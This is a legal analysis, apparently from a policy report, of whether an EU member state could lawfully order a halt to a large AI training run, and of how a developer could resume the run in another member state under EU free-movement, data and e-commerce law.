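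The European Court of Justice distinguished goods from services in *Her Majesty's Customs and Excise v Gerhart Schindler and Jörg Schindler* (1994). The Schindlers, agents of a German public lottery, had mailed advertisements and application forms to people in Britain, and customs officers confiscated the envelopes. They argued that the printed papers were goods. The Court replied that the papers served only to let people take part in a lottery, which is a service. It would probably treat disks carrying a checkpoint the same way. But if State A also banned shipping chips to State B, that would be a separate restriction on exports of goods.

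### What counts as a restriction

The restriction test also comes from *Gebhard* and covers any national measure "liable to hinder or make less attractive" the exercise of a Treaty freedom. Such a measure must have a recognised justification and be proportionate, and it must normally apply without discrimination.

The word "liable" sets a low threshold. The developer only has to prove that the order could make cross-border business harder or less attractive, not that it has driven away any customers or investors.

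Public security can justify even an order that discriminates by nationality. But the Court interprets this ground strictly, and a ministry whose stated concern is the technology will struggle to explain why the owner's nationality matters. None of the three versions should therefore mention nationality.

Even a neutrally worded order can discriminate. The European Commission's 2017 *Guide to the Case Law of the European Court of Justice* on establishment quotes *Blanco Pérez* (2010), in which the Court treated a rule as indirectly discriminatory if it is by its nature likely to affect nationals of other member states more and to put them at a particular disadvantage. State A should expect this objection if it sets its threshold just above its own laboratory's largest training run and just below a French competitor's.

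Exempting runs that have already started is risky for a similar reason. The guide also covers *Attanasio* (2010), on an Italian rule that required a minimum distance between filling stations. The rule applied only to new stations and so favoured companies already on the Italian market, and the Court found that it restricted freedom of establishment. If the general ban spared current runs, it would favour the laboratories already in State A and let the run that worries the ministry continue.

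### Why treating everyone alike is not enough

A ban on all training, local or foreign, can still be an obstacle to the internal market. The Court once came close to saying otherwise. In *Debauve* (1980), when there was no EU legislation on the matter, it held that Belgium's ban on television advertising did not restrict services as long as it treated all broadcasts identically, whatever their origin.

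By the 1990s the Court had moved away from this view. In *Schindler*, the British ban on large lotteries applied to organisers of any nationality, so the Belgian and Luxembourg governments argued that it was not a restriction. The Court disagreed because the ban completely prevented foreign lotteries from selling tickets in Britain, but it upheld the ban as justified.

The Court also considered whether lotteries were harmful enough to be treated like the trade in illegal drugs, which every member state prohibits. It found that they were not, because they were commonplace across the EU. It would reach the same conclusion about large training runs, which State A's neighbours permit and in some cases subsidise.

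*Schindler* concerned a ban imposed by the country where the customers lived. State A would be restricting a company in its own country, so the closer case is the European Court of Justice's *Alpine Investments BV v Minister van Financiën* (1995). Alpine Investments was a Dutch company that dealt in commodities futures and had clients in the Netherlands, Belgium, France and the United Kingdom. In 1991, after complaints from investors at home and abroad, the Dutch finance minister forbade it to telephone potential clients without their prior written consent.

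The Dutch and British governments pointed out that the ban applied generally and gave Dutch firms no advantage. The Court accepted both points but still found a restriction, because the ban deprived the company of a quick and direct way to reach clients in other member states. The Netherlands was restricting one of its own companies, but a company can rely on the freedom to provide services against its home state if its clients are in another member state. It doesn't need to name an existing client, because the freedom also covers offers to potential ones.

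This reasoning fits Version 3 almost exactly. A developer that sells across borders could also use it to challenge the other two versions, since losing the new model is worse than losing a sales technique. In this case, too, the Court eventually upheld the ban.

State A would have a stronger case if AI models counted as goods. In *Groenveld* (1979) the Court accepted a Dutch rule that stopped sausage makers from using horsemeat, because it applied equally to sausages for the home market and for export. A ban on training also restricts production. But the developer in the example sells online access to its models, which is a service, so a court would apply *Alpine Investments* instead.

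One part of *Alpine Investments* helps State A. The Court held that a prohibition is not a restriction merely because other member states apply less strict rules. State A therefore doesn't have to match the most permissive country in the EU. The developer has to show that the order itself hinders cross-border business, not just that State B allows the training. This is not difficult for a developer with customers in a dozen member states, but a court should still require it.

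Some scholars think the Court has gone too far. *Goods, Persons, Services and Capital in the European Union* (2019) describes the shift from discrimination to a wider idea of restriction across all four freedoms. Spaventa (2004) argued that neither discrimination nor access to the market explains the judgments since *Gebhard*. In her view, the Court had begun to protect citizens whether or not they moved, taking on the role of national constitutional courts. State A can cite this criticism, but a judge in an ordinary national court must follow the existing case law.

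### Equal burdens that fall outside the freedoms

Article 56 still has a limit, and State A's lawyers will want to know whether the order falls outside it. In *Mobistar and Belgacom Mobile* (2005), the European Court of Justice held that a measure falls outside Article 56 if its only effect is to add costs and it affects domestic and cross-border services in the same way. Two operators had challenged taxes that two Belgian municipalities charged on mobile-phone masts and antennas, at 100,000 Belgian francs (roughly €2,500) each. The taxes might make calls to and from Belgium more expensive, but they could do the same to calls within the country.

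Tobler (2005), in *Finally*, saw this as the first time the Court had used the *Keck* approach outside goods. In *Keck* (1993), the Court had let member states regulate how shops sell goods, provided the rules affect domestic and imported products equally. In *Alpine Investments*, the Dutch and British governments had asked the Court to extend this approach to services, without success.

A halt order does much more than add costs, so the *Mobistar* exception doesn't cover it. The Court repeated that exception ten years later in *Berlington Hungary* (2015). Hungary had increased the tax on slot machines in amusement arcades fivefold and then banned the machines outside casinos. The Court left it to the national judge to decide whether the tax was heavy enough to be a restriction, but it held that the ban was one.

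The exception is useful if State A would consider a milder measure. A modest charge per chip or a fee for registering large runs might not need any justification, provided that local and foreign developers pay the same. But a charge so high that nobody could afford to train would in effect be a ban.

A fine for failing to report a run may also be legally safe. In *Texdata Software* (2013), which the European Commission includes in its guide on establishment, Austria penalised companies that did not file their accounts, including foreign companies with an Austrian branch. The Court found that the penalties would not discourage companies from opening a branch, because they could avoid them by meeting a filing duty that EU law imposes in every member state. State A's reporting duty would be purely national, so the case offers only limited support.

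Another argument for Version 2 is that a single run has too little to do with trade between member states. In *Grogan* (1991), Irish student associations had distributed information about abortion clinics abroad. According to the passages on services in the European Commission's *Guide to the Case Law of the European Court of Justice* (2016), the Court found the link between the students and the clinics too tenuous for a ban on the information to count as restricting the clinics' services. State A could argue that the link between a half-trained model and the hospitals that might one day pay for it is also too tenuous.

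This argument would probably fail, because the students weren't acting for the clinics, whereas the developer is training the model to sell access to it. The argument would be stronger if the run were an experiment that the developer never meant to sell, but the run in the example is commercial.

### When everything happens in one country

The exception for purely domestic cases comes closest to freeing State A entirely from Articles 49 and 56. The European Court of Justice's *Fernand Ullens de Schooten v État belge* (2016) shows how strict the exception can be. Ullens de Schooten, a Belgian, had run a medical laboratory in Belgium. After criminal convictions connected with its illegal operation, he sued the Belgian state for about €35 million, arguing that the rule on who could run a laboratory breached the freedom of establishment.

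The Commission had earlier taken the same view of that rule, and Belgium had amended it. Yet the Court held that Ullens de Schooten could not derive any rights from the Treaty freedoms, because every fact in his case was confined to Belgium.

In *Bringing Clarity to the Purely Internal Situations Rule*, Pohto (2018) says a purely internal situation lacks an "interstate element". State A's developer will look for one in three places, and the ministry should check them too before it relies on this argument.

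Shareholders are the easiest to check. Under the case law in the Commission's guide on establishment, an EU resident or company can rely on Article 49 if it holds enough of a company in another member state to have definite influence over its decisions. A Dutch investor with a controlling stake in the developer therefore brings the case within the Treaty, while a few foreign owners of small stakes probably don't. American control is not enough, but many American groups hold their European businesses through an Irish or Dutch company, which can rely on Article 49.

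The freedom to provide services applies if there are customers in another member state, and after *Alpine Investments* potential customers may be enough. The third possible link is the supply of computing power. If a cloud company established in another member state owns the servers in State A, or if part of the run uses chips in State B, the order interrupts a cross-border service. A large training run very likely has at least one of these links, though one carried out by a university or a defence contractor might not.

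The argument can be made for Version 2, because that version binds named companies whose ownership and contracts a judge can examine. It cannot succeed for Version 3, because an order not to train abroad creates a link with other countries even if the company had none before.

Under Version 1, State A might defeat a damages claim by a purely local developer, as Belgium defeated Ullens de Schooten's claim. The ban itself would still be open to challenge. The Court answers questions about the freedoms despite domestic facts in four situations, including when someone asks a national court to annul a rule that also binds people from other member states. The Commission can also bring its own case. The Court explained in *Ullens de Schooten* that it then examines whether a measure can deter foreign operators in general, not whether it has harmed a particular one.

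The strength of this defence also depends partly on the national judge. According to a commentary published on EU Law Analysis (2016), the Court will apply the four exceptions only if the referring judge explains why one of them fits. The developer should therefore prove its foreign links in the national court at the start. If State A wants to use this defence, it should find out who owns the developer, who supplies its chips and where its customers are before it signs the order.

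### Whether the Services Directive applies

The Services Directive of 2006 sets more detailed rules for many of the services that Articles 49 and 56 protect. It defines a service as a self-employed economic activity, normally provided for remuneration. A developer that trains its own model doesn't fit this definition well, because nobody pays it for the run. It could argue that training is one stage of the service it sells later, as posting tickets was one stage of running a lottery in *Schindler*. But the lottery was already selling tickets, whereas an unfinished model earns nothing. Training for a paying client and renting out chips are both services. The directive excludes banking, telecoms networks, transport, gambling, healthcare and several other fields, but not cloud computing.

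A data-centre operator can therefore use the directive even if the developer can't, and arguing that the facts are purely domestic may not stop it. Dutch authorities have been adept at making that argument, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-31/16, Visser Vastgoed*. The case concerned a local plan that limited the kinds of shop allowed on an industrial estate, and in 2018 the Court held that the directive's chapter on establishment applies even when all the facts are confined to one member state.

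For Version 1 this matters mainly if the ban allows exceptions. If data centres may host large runs with a permit, the rule is an authorisation scheme, and the directive requires the criteria for such schemes to be clear, objective and public in advance. A ban without permits avoids those rules but is harder to defend as proportionate. For operators from other member states that provide services in State A temporarily, Article 16 of the directive accepts only public policy, public security, public health and the environment as grounds for restrictions. This limits State A little, since it would rely on public security anyway.

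Version 3 has a more serious problem, because Article 19 forbids a member state to impose requirements on a customer that restrict the use of a service from a provider in another member state, and it contains no exception for public security. The developer is such a customer when it rents chips in State B. In *Rina Services* (2015) the Court refused to let Italy rely on grounds in the Treaty to justify a requirement that Article 14 of the directive prohibits outright. The developer will argue that Article 19 works in the same way. If that is right, State A could lose without any judge considering the danger.

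State A can answer that its order concerns training, not chip rental, and that the developer can still use rented chips for anything else. Recital 9 of the directive gives this some support, because it excludes from the directive's scope rules, such as building standards, that don't specifically regulate or affect a service. But large-scale training is a main reason to rent thousands of AI chips, and a court may find the distinction artificial. A government that wants Version 3 should get advice on Article 19 before it works much on the evidence of danger.

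The findings in the table concern only whether there is a restriction, not whether State A could justify it.

| Version | Freedom engaged | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General ban on training above a compute threshold in State A | Establishment, for laboratories and data-centre operators from other member states; services, for computing power sold to foreign clients | Restriction, even if the ban treats everyone alike; a purely local developer may be unable to claim damages |
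| 2. Order against one named run | Services, if the developer, the operator or the customers are in different member states; establishment, if a company from another member state controls the developer or the operator | Probably a restriction; none if ownership, customers and computing power are all domestic |
| 3. Order to a company in State A not to train anywhere | Establishment, for a subsidiary or data centre in State B; services, for chips rented there | Almost certainly a restriction; possible separate breach of Article 19 of the Services Directive |

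## How the developer can continue in another member state

To continue training after State A orders a halt, the developer must load its last checkpoint onto other machines. Renting chips in State B is usually the quickest way to get them. The developer can also hand the run to a subsidiary it already has there, set up a new subsidiary, or move its registered seat, which takes months. EU law protects each of these moves, and State A has a formal say only in the transfer of the registered seat.

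### Renting chips or using a subsidiary

A developer that rents chips stays in State A, pays a cloud company in State B and controls the machines over the internet. The right to buy such a service under Article 56 TFEU goes back to *Luisi and Carbone* (1984), a case that arose after Italy had fined two residents for taking more foreign currency abroad than its rules allowed. They said they had needed the money for tourism and medical treatment. The Court held that people may go to another member state to receive a service, and gave tourists, patients and business travellers as examples, though a developer renting chips does not need to travel.

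If the order covers only the training run in one building, the company can rent chips in State B without breaching it. If the order forbids the company to train anywhere, renting those chips does breach it, and State A's government can fine the company and its managers because they are still there. A cautious developer would then hand the run to a separate company in State B.

Article 49 TFEU gives companies the right to set up agencies, branches and subsidiaries in other member states, which lawyers call secondary establishment. The European Commission's guide on establishment quotes *Daily Mail* (1988), where the Court said companies generally use their freedom of establishment this way. A subsidiary in State B is a separate legal person under that state's law. An order addressed to its parent doesn't bind it, and State A's inspectors can't enter its data centre. State A could order the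 parent to use its control over the subsidiary to prevent the training, but it would then be openly restricting business in another member state.

The guide also quotes *Lidl Belgium* (2008), which confirms that freedom of establishment covers a permanent establishment without legal personality, such as a branch. But a branch protects the developer less, because it belongs to the same company as the office in State A, and an order addressed to that company also covers what the branch does.

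A developer without a subsidiary in State B can set one up fairly quickly. Directive 2019/1151 requires member states to let founders register common types of private company online, normally within ten working days if one of the founders is itself a company. The subsidiary will also need a bank account, staff and a contract for chips, so the whole process will probably take several weeks. It would have to rent existing computing capacity, because a new data centre takes years to build.

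State A will rarely succeed by objecting that the developer is only trying to escape the order. In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple had registered a company in England, where it never traded, to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement. The Court held that choosing the member state with the least restrictive company law is not in itself an abuse. In *Cadbury Schweppes* (2006), a tax case, it allowed states to act against "wholly artificial" arrangements, but not against a subsidiary that carries on a real business with its own premises, staff and equipment. A subsidiary that operates thousands of chips would easily pass that test, but a letterbox company whose engineers all work in State A might not.

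For services, State A could cite *TV10* (1994). The Court allowed the Netherlands to treat a broadcaster in Luxembourg as a domestic one if it had set up there to avoid Dutch rules and aimed its programmes wholly or mainly at the Netherlands. The developer in the example sells to customers in a dozen countries, so State A would struggle to show that the business in State B mainly serves State A's market.

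### Moving the registered seat

Moving a company's seat is more complicated, because a company exists only under the law of a particular state. Cartesio, a Hungarian limited partnership, wanted to move its head office to Italy and remain a Hungarian partnership, but the Hungarian registration court refused. In *Cartesio* (C-210/06, decided in 2008), the Court of Justice accepted the refusal, because each member state may decide what connection a company must have with its territory to exist under its law. But the Court added that if another member state allows the company to convert into a company under that state's law, the home state may not prevent the conversion unless an overriding public interest justifies doing so.

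Polbud, a Polish company, wanted to make such a conversion by moving its registered office to Luxembourg, but the Polish registry refused to delete it from the register because it had not gone through liquidation. The Court held in *Polbud* (C-106/16, 2017) that freedom of establishment covers moving the registered office alone, even if the company does all its real business in the old state, as long as it meets the new state's conditions. The Court also held that Poland's demand for a liquidation went further than necessary, and that Poland could not presume that every company leaving in this way was abusing its rights.

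Directive 2019/2121 has since created a common procedure for limited liability companies. The company must publish its plan at least a month before the shareholders vote on it, and creditors have three months to ask for safeguards. An authority in the state of departure, such as a court or a notary, then has three months to check the conversion and issue a certificate, or up to six if it needs to investigate. It must refuse if it finds the conversion serves an abusive or fraudulent purpose, such as evading national law.

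State A could therefore delay a conversion that the developer starts just after receiving a halt order, although the authority would have to examine the facts rather than assume abuse. Even without a dispute, the procedure takes too long to save a three-month run. Moving the seat also does not move the chips, so an order against the run in State A's data centre would still apply.

Moving the seat makes more sense as preparation for an order, and a developer that expects one might leave early. Once the company has its seat elsewhere, State A loses its basis for ordering it not to train anywhere. The company keeps its debts and obligations when it converts, including existing fines, and it may face a tax bill. The European Commission's guide quotes the Court's warning that the Treaty does not guarantee that a company can move its place of management without tax consequences.

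### Forbidding the developer to move the checkpoint

State A might try to prevent this by ordering the developer to keep the checkpoint within its borders. The main obstacle is *Regulation (EU) 2018/1807* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2018), which protects the free flow of non-personal data. Article 4 prohibits data localisation requirements unless they are justified on grounds of public security and proportionate.

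The regulation covers companies that process data for their own needs as well as those that sell data processing. It defines a data localisation requirement as any obligation, prohibition or condition that requires data to be processed in a particular member state or "hinders the processing of data in any other Member State". An order to stop a training run in one building doesn't require processing in a particular state or hinder it in another. A clause that forbids the developer to copy the checkpoint to State B clearly hinders processing there, and so does an order not to train anywhere.

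State A could argue that the ban covers only general rules and not an order to one company, because the definition refers to requirements in laws, regulations, administrative provisions or consistent administrative practice. But recital 22 exempts decisions addressed to a specific person, and only from the duty to inform the Commission. That exemption would hardly be necessary if the whole regulation excluded such decisions. A halt order will also normally rest on a statute, which is a law within the definition. The drafter should assume that the ban applies.

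Under Recital 18, State A may invoke only public security, so arguments about consumer protection or the environment would not help. The regulation also leaves national security to the member states, but this is no more likely to save the order than the similar clause in the AI Act.

Parts of a checkpoint may be personal data, because models can memorise names and other details from their training text. The GDPR then also applies. It forbids member states to restrict the movement of personal data within the EU on data protection grounds, whereas State A's grounds would be security. State A would still have to justify the restriction under the Treaty, so calling the checkpoint personal data would help it little.

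The 2018 regulation helps State A examine the training run but does not let it stop the run. Under Article 5, a company may not refuse an authority access to data on the ground that the data are in another member state. If State A's law entitles an authority to inspect the checkpoint or the training records, the developer must provide access wherever it stores them, and State A can fine it if it doesn't. State A can also ask State B's authorities for help. If the developer abuses its rights and the authority needs the data urgently, State A may order the developer to bring the data back temporarily, but it must inform the Commission if this lasts more than 180 days.

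On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing the 2018 regulation, among other laws, through a Digital Omnibus separate from the one that amended the AI Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus Regulation*. The ban would remain under the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a negotiating draft from June that moves it into the Data Act, the EU's 2023 law on access to data, and keeps the same definition of public security.

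The reform had not replaced the 2018 regulation by autumn 2026. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the European Parliament would begin once its members had agreed on their own position. The drafter should check the state of the reform before signing the order, mainly to cite the right law.

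State A will find few examples of how governments use the security exception, at least in Sweden. The two responsible Swedish agencies report on Verksamt, an official website for businesses, that nobody has notified them of a new localisation requirement since 2019 (*Data localisation requirements*).

### Whether export controls reach the model weights

Export control law is unlikely to offer a way around these limits, because the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, mainly controls exports out of the EU. The regulation covers items with both civil and military uses, including software and technology sent electronically, so it could in principle cover a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. But sending the weights from State A to State B is not an export out of the EU.

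Article 11 contains two exceptions for transfers within the EU. One requires a company to get a licence to transfer the most sensitive items, listed in Annex IV, such as certain stealth and missile technology. Annex IV does not name model weights, and neither did the much longer Annex I when the EU last updated it in late 2025. Annex I does include software specially designed to operate or deliver intrusion tools, but that description fits a hacking toolkit better than a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking.

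The other exception lets State A require a licence for other dual-use items if three conditions are met. The final destination must be outside the EU, a direct export there from State A must need a licence, and no processing of the items may be planned in State B. A developer that wants to finish the model in State B does not meet the first condition, and very likely does not meet the third, because further training would count as processing.

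State A may find it easier to stop the developer from sending the checkpoint outside the EU, for example to the United States or Britain, than to State B. Article 9 allows a member state to prohibit or require a licence for the export of unlisted dual-use items for reasons of public security, provided it notifies the Commission and the other member states.

### Copying the checkpoint takes hours

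The following figures are calculated from stated assumptions, not measured. Suppose the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To resume training, the developer needs their current values and the running averages that the software uses to determine the next adjustment. A common method takes 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for a working copy, 4 for a more precise copy, and 4 for each of two running averages.

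The checkpoint is then 1.05 trillion × 14 bytes, or about 14.7 terabytes. That is 117.6 trillion bits, which take 11,760 seconds to send at 10 gigabits a second. The table also gives figures for the working copy alone, which is enough to use the model but not to continue training properly, and for a training text of 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) at 4 bytes each. The times in the table are correct only if the developer can use the full speed of the connection.

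| What the developer copies | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 14.7 terabytes | About 3.3 hours | About 20 minutes |
| Working copy of the parameters | 2.1 terabytes | 28 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| Training text | 60 terabytes | About 13 hours | 80 minutes |

Even if the connection runs at half speed, the checkpoint arrives the same day. The training text doesn't change during the run, so the developer can copy it in advance. The developer may also store backup checkpoints in another country in case of fire or hardware failure. If so, a ban on transfers comes too late, so State A should ask where the backups are before relying on one.

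### Chips and power decide how long the move takes

Finding enough chips in another member state is much harder for the developer than copying its files there. Suppose a training run needs 10,000 chips for 90 days and State A stops it halfway. The remaining work is 450,000 chip-days. With 10,000 equally fast chips in State B, the developer finishes in another 45 days, as it would have in State A. With 2,000 chips, it needs 225 days. This calculation assumes that the chips work as efficiently in a smaller group and that the model fits on them.

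The chips must also be close together and on a very fast network, because they constantly exchange results during training. A cloud provider with 10,000 free chips spread over six sites therefore can't meet the developer's needs. If the chips in State B are a different type, the engineers may have to adapt and test the software, which can take days or weeks.

The French AI developer Mistral is an example of how a company could continue in another member state. In March 2026 it was reported to have borrowed $830 million for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, with about 13,800 Nvidia chips and 44 megawatts of power. A month earlier, it had announced a €1.2 billion investment in Sweden, including a data centre in Borlänge that its partner EcoDataCenter was due to open in 2027.

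If France were State A and Sweden State B, the date of the order would matter a lot. Before Borlänge opens, Mistral would have to rent chips from someone else. Afterwards it would have its own site and could make room there by pausing other work, such as experiments or serving customers. A developer can therefore use its chips abroad even when they are busy, as long as it considers the interrupted run more important than their current work.

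Power is the other limit. The reported figures for Bruyères-le-Châtel come to about 3.2 kilowatts per chip, so 10,000 such chips would need about 32 megawatts. A developer that buys chips also needs a site that can power them, and a new grid connection of this size can take years.

State B's government may also have computing power to offer. The German supercomputer JUPITER in Jülich, for example, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Users normally have to apply for time on it, but a government that wanted to attract the developer might speed up the process, subject to the rules on public funding and access.

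Before issuing the order, State A can estimate how long it would delay the run by finding out what computing capacity the developer owns and rents abroad, how long the rental contracts last, and how much of that capacity the developer could free up. If the developer could free up 10,000 suitable chips, the order may delay the run by days. If it has nothing abroad and State B's data centres are full, the order would achieve far more, because the delay could last months.

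### What happened after the Irish and Dutch moratoria

Ireland and the Netherlands have both restricted new data centres, mainly because of pressure on their electricity grids. In November 2021 the Irish energy regulator told the grid operators to consider an applicant's location and its ability to generate its own power. EirGrid, the transmission operator, then effectively stopped accepting new data centres in the Dublin area and expected this to last until 2028. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a new policy that lets data centres connect if they provide generation or storage to match their demand.

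The industry kept growing in the meantime because projects that already had grid contracts went ahead. Data centres used 14 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2021 and 22 per cent in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Ireland would probably have attracted more investment without the restrictions, but these figures do not show how much more or where it went instead.

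In the Netherlands, Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centres for about a year from July 2019. In February 2022 the national government paused approvals for the very largest ones for nine months, and it later confined them to a few places in the north. Meta dropped its plan for a huge data centre in Zeewolde, which had also met strong local opposition, in July 2022.

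Meta announced a €1 billion data centre in Talavera de la Reina, Spain, in March 2022, months before it gave up the Dutch one, so the timing doesn't show that the Spanish project replaced the Dutch one. Some investment also stayed in the Netherlands, where Google announced a €600 million data centre in the northern province of Groningen in 2024.

State A can learn little from this about its own order. Both countries restricted new data centres and left existing ones running, whereas a halt order would stop a run in progress without restricting new data centres. A company planning a data centre compares land, power, taxes and distance to customers years ahead, but a developer whose run has been interrupted needs chips for a few weeks and may accept a poor location.

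The two cases are more relevant to a general ban on large training runs, because such a ban would affect where companies build next. They suggest that investors would react gradually and that projects already under way might continue. They also show that State B may have limits of its own. In 2023, a developer that wanted to move a run to Dublin could have used existing data centres there but could not have counted on a new one.

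### What State A can do about services from State B

Once the model is finished, the developer will want to sell access to it from State B, including to customers in State A. Online services fall under the e-Commerce Directive (Directive 2000/31). Under its country-of-origin principle, the member state where the provider is established regulates the service, and other member states may restrict it only under narrow conditions.

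The Court of Justice clarified those conditions on 16 June 2026, sitting as the Grand Chamber, its larger formation for important cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Information society services* (2026) describes the two French disputes behind the judgment. The Czech companies WebGroup Czech Republic and NKL Associates objected to a decree that required pornographic websites to verify users' ages. The French company Coyote System objected to a decree that lets the authorities stop driving-assistance services from passing on users' reports of certain roadside checks.

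The Court applied the principle to a broad range of rules. Sousa (2026) points out in *CJEU* that these include general criminal and road traffic laws if those laws govern how someone provides an online service. García Vidal (2026) writes in *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State* that a security purpose doesn't exempt a rule either. State A therefore can't avoid the principle by putting its rule in a criminal code or a security statute.

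State A can still act under the judgment. France could not impose its general obligations directly on all providers in other member states, but it could use its general law as the basis for an individual order to a named provider. Such an order is allowed only if the service harms public security or another recognised interest, or presents a serious and grave risk of doing so, and the order must be proportionate. So State A could have one statute for everyone on its territory and apply it to a provider in State B by a separate decision.

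Before it does so, State A must ask State B to take appropriate measures itself. It must also notify State B and the Commission of what it intends to do, as the Court of Justice of the European Union explains in its monthly digest. García Vidal adds that State A may proceed only if State B has failed to act or has taken inadequate measures. State B can therefore delay State A's action but cannot veto it. The directive sets no deadline for State B's reply, so State A's letter should set a short one and explain why.

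If State A skips these steps, it may be unable to enforce its measure. In *Airbnb Ireland* (2019), the Court held that France could not enforce a rule against an online provider in Ireland because France had not given the required notice. In urgent cases State A may act first, but must inform State B and the Commission as soon as possible and give its reasons. Urgency is easier to show if the model has just started to cause harm than if State A has known for months when the model would go on sale.

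An order of this kind affects only the service offered in State A. It could make the model harder to use there, which helps if the government is worried about local criminals, although some users would get round the block by connecting through another country. It would not stop a model from escaping its developer's control in State B. The developer could also argue that, once the model is on the market, only the Commission can act against it under Chapter V of the AI Act.

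To gain the protection of the country-of-origin principle by making State B its home state, the developer would have to run the service from a real business there, such as a subsidiary. Renting chips in State B is not enough, because under the directive a provider is established where it carries on its business from a fixed base, wherever its servers are. If the developer keeps its offices and staff in State A and runs the finished model on machines in State B, State A is still the home state and can regulate the service without asking State B, although Article 56 TFEU still protects sales to customers abroad.

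Training a model for internal use is probably not an online service. The directive applies to "information society services", which providers normally supply for payment, at a distance, by electronic means and at the individual request of a recipient. Nobody pays for the training run, which is also a problem for the developer under the Services Directive, and no recipient has requested it. State A therefore doesn't have to follow the *WebGroup* procedure merely to stop training on its own territory. The developer may again point to the service it plans to sell, but the directive protects the provision of online services, and the developer can still sell access to its earlier models.

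Renting out chips over the internet, by contrast, fits the definition. If State A forbids the developer from renting chips in State B, the cloud provider there can argue that State A is restricting its service. State A would then need to ask State B to act against a provider that State B considers lawful. An order not to train anywhere would face this obstacle in addition to Article 19 of the Services Directive.

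## Showing a genuine threat to public security

State A will rely mainly on public security to justify its order, but the Treaty doesn't define the term. Its meaning comes from the judgments of the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), which has accepted this justification for measures on oil supplies and on chemical exports to Iraq, but rejected it for measures on gravel.

### The grounds State A can plead

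The Treaty allows restrictions on establishment and services on grounds of public policy, public security and public health. Koutrakos notes in *Public Security Exceptions and EU Free Movement Law* that public security is an exception to all four freedoms. Article 36 lists it for goods, alongside public morality and the protection of health and life. Article 65 lists it for capital but omits public health.

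Public policy translates the French *ordre public* and covers a society's basic rules and values. Public security covers internal and external threats to the survival of the state and its population. The Court applies much the same test to both, so a government can plead them together.

The Court accepts further reasons for non-discriminatory rules, such as preventing fraud. Lawyers call these overriding reasons in the public interest. Under the CJEU's *Commission v Belgium* (2000), a rule justified on these grounds must also apply to everyone operating in the country and protect an interest that the rules of the provider's home state don't already protect.

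Overriding reasons have a lower threshold. In the gambling cases, the Court usually accepted the government's aim without much discussion and went straight to proportionality. State A could therefore plead crime prevention as a fallback, provided its order rests on a statute that binds everyone. Pleading crime prevention alone would be risky, because the 2018 regulation on non-personal data, for one, accepts only public security as a justification.

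| Ground | Source | Can it justify open discrimination by nationality? | Use for a halt order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public security | Articles 36, 52, 62 and 65 TFEU | Yes, if the threat requires it | Main ground |
| Public policy | Articles 36, 52, 62 and 65 TFEU | Yes, if the threat requires it | Second ground, especially for risks that other countries tolerate |
| Public health | Articles 36, 52 and 62 TFEU | Yes, if the threat requires it | Useful if the ministry fears that the model could help people make pathogens |
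| Overriding reasons, such as crime prevention | Case law | No | Fallback for a neutral measure |
| Economic aims | None | No | None |

A government can't avoid the ban on economic aims by presenting them as public security concerns, according to CEE Legal Matters' *Nothing is cast in concrete except for the free movement of capital*. A security measure may still have economic side effects, but the developer's lawyers will search the minister's speeches about AI and jobs for evidence that the real aim was economic.

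### An interest important enough to protect

The Court requires a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. The formula in *Commission v Belgium* does not include the word "present", although the Commission had argued for it and the Court requires a present threat when a state expels an EU citizen. This gives State A some room to argue that a danger can be genuine before it is immediate.

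*Campus Oil* (1984) is still the best authority on which interests qualify. Ireland required importers to buy part of their petroleum products from its only refinery, which the state owned, at prices set by the government. The government wanted to keep the refinery open in case foreign supplies failed. The Court accepted that this was a matter of public security, because the country's institutions, its essential public services and even the survival of its inhabitants depended on petroleum.

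The judgment also helps State A rely on public security despite the AI Act. EU legislation already dealt with oil shortages, but the Court found that it did not unconditionally guarantee Ireland a minimum supply, so Ireland could still rely on public security. Koutrakos infers that member states have more freedom to act alone when their most vital interests are at stake, even where EU legislation exists. State A can likewise argue that the Act does not guarantee that anyone will stop a dangerous training run. This argument is unlikely to succeed if a court has already held that the Act regulates training exhaustively.

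Few other interests have ranked as high. Kontak, in *The application of public policy and public security reasons*, examines golden shares, which give a government special rights in a company it has privatised. He finds only one case in which the Court upheld them, a 2002 case about the rights Belgium had kept in its gas companies.

*Xella* (2023) shows what does not meet the public security test. Xella Magyarország, a Hungarian building materials company with foreign owners, wanted to buy a Hungarian quarry. The government vetoed the purchase to protect the local supply of gravel, sand and clay, according to *Check out my gravel pit* (2023) on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog. The CJEU (2023) ruled that this supply was not a fundamental interest of society, unlike the supply of petroleum, telecommunications and energy. It also found no genuine threat, since Xella was already buying about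 90 per cent of the quarry's output before the sale.

State A should pass this part of the test fairly easily. If it fears that a model will attack hospitals, the electricity grid or the payment system, or help someone make a biological weapon, the interests at stake are at least as important as fuel. It should still name those interests specifically, because a judge cannot compare "the risks of advanced AI" with petroleum or gravel.

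### Goods that someone might misuse

A ministry that wants to stop training usually can't prove that anyone intends harm, but two export cases suggest that it may not have to.

In the CJEU's *Criminal proceedings against Aimé Richardt and Les Accessoires Scientifiques SNC* (1991), a French company sold the Soviet Union a machine for making a type of computer memory. Luxembourg's customs officers seized the machine at the airport because the company had French papers but no Luxembourg transit licence. The Court held that a member state may require special authorisation for the transit of strategic goods on grounds of public security, even when another member state has already let them through.

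*Leifer* (1995) concerned German businessmen accused of supplying Iraq with equipment and chemicals without export licences. The CJEU held that Germany could require an applicant to show that such goods were for civil use. Germany could also refuse a licence if the goods were objectively suitable for military use, depending on circumstances such as the political situation in the destination country. In *Leifer* and its companion case *Werner*, the Court accepted that public security includes external security, so a serious disturbance of a state's foreign relations can be enough to threaten it.

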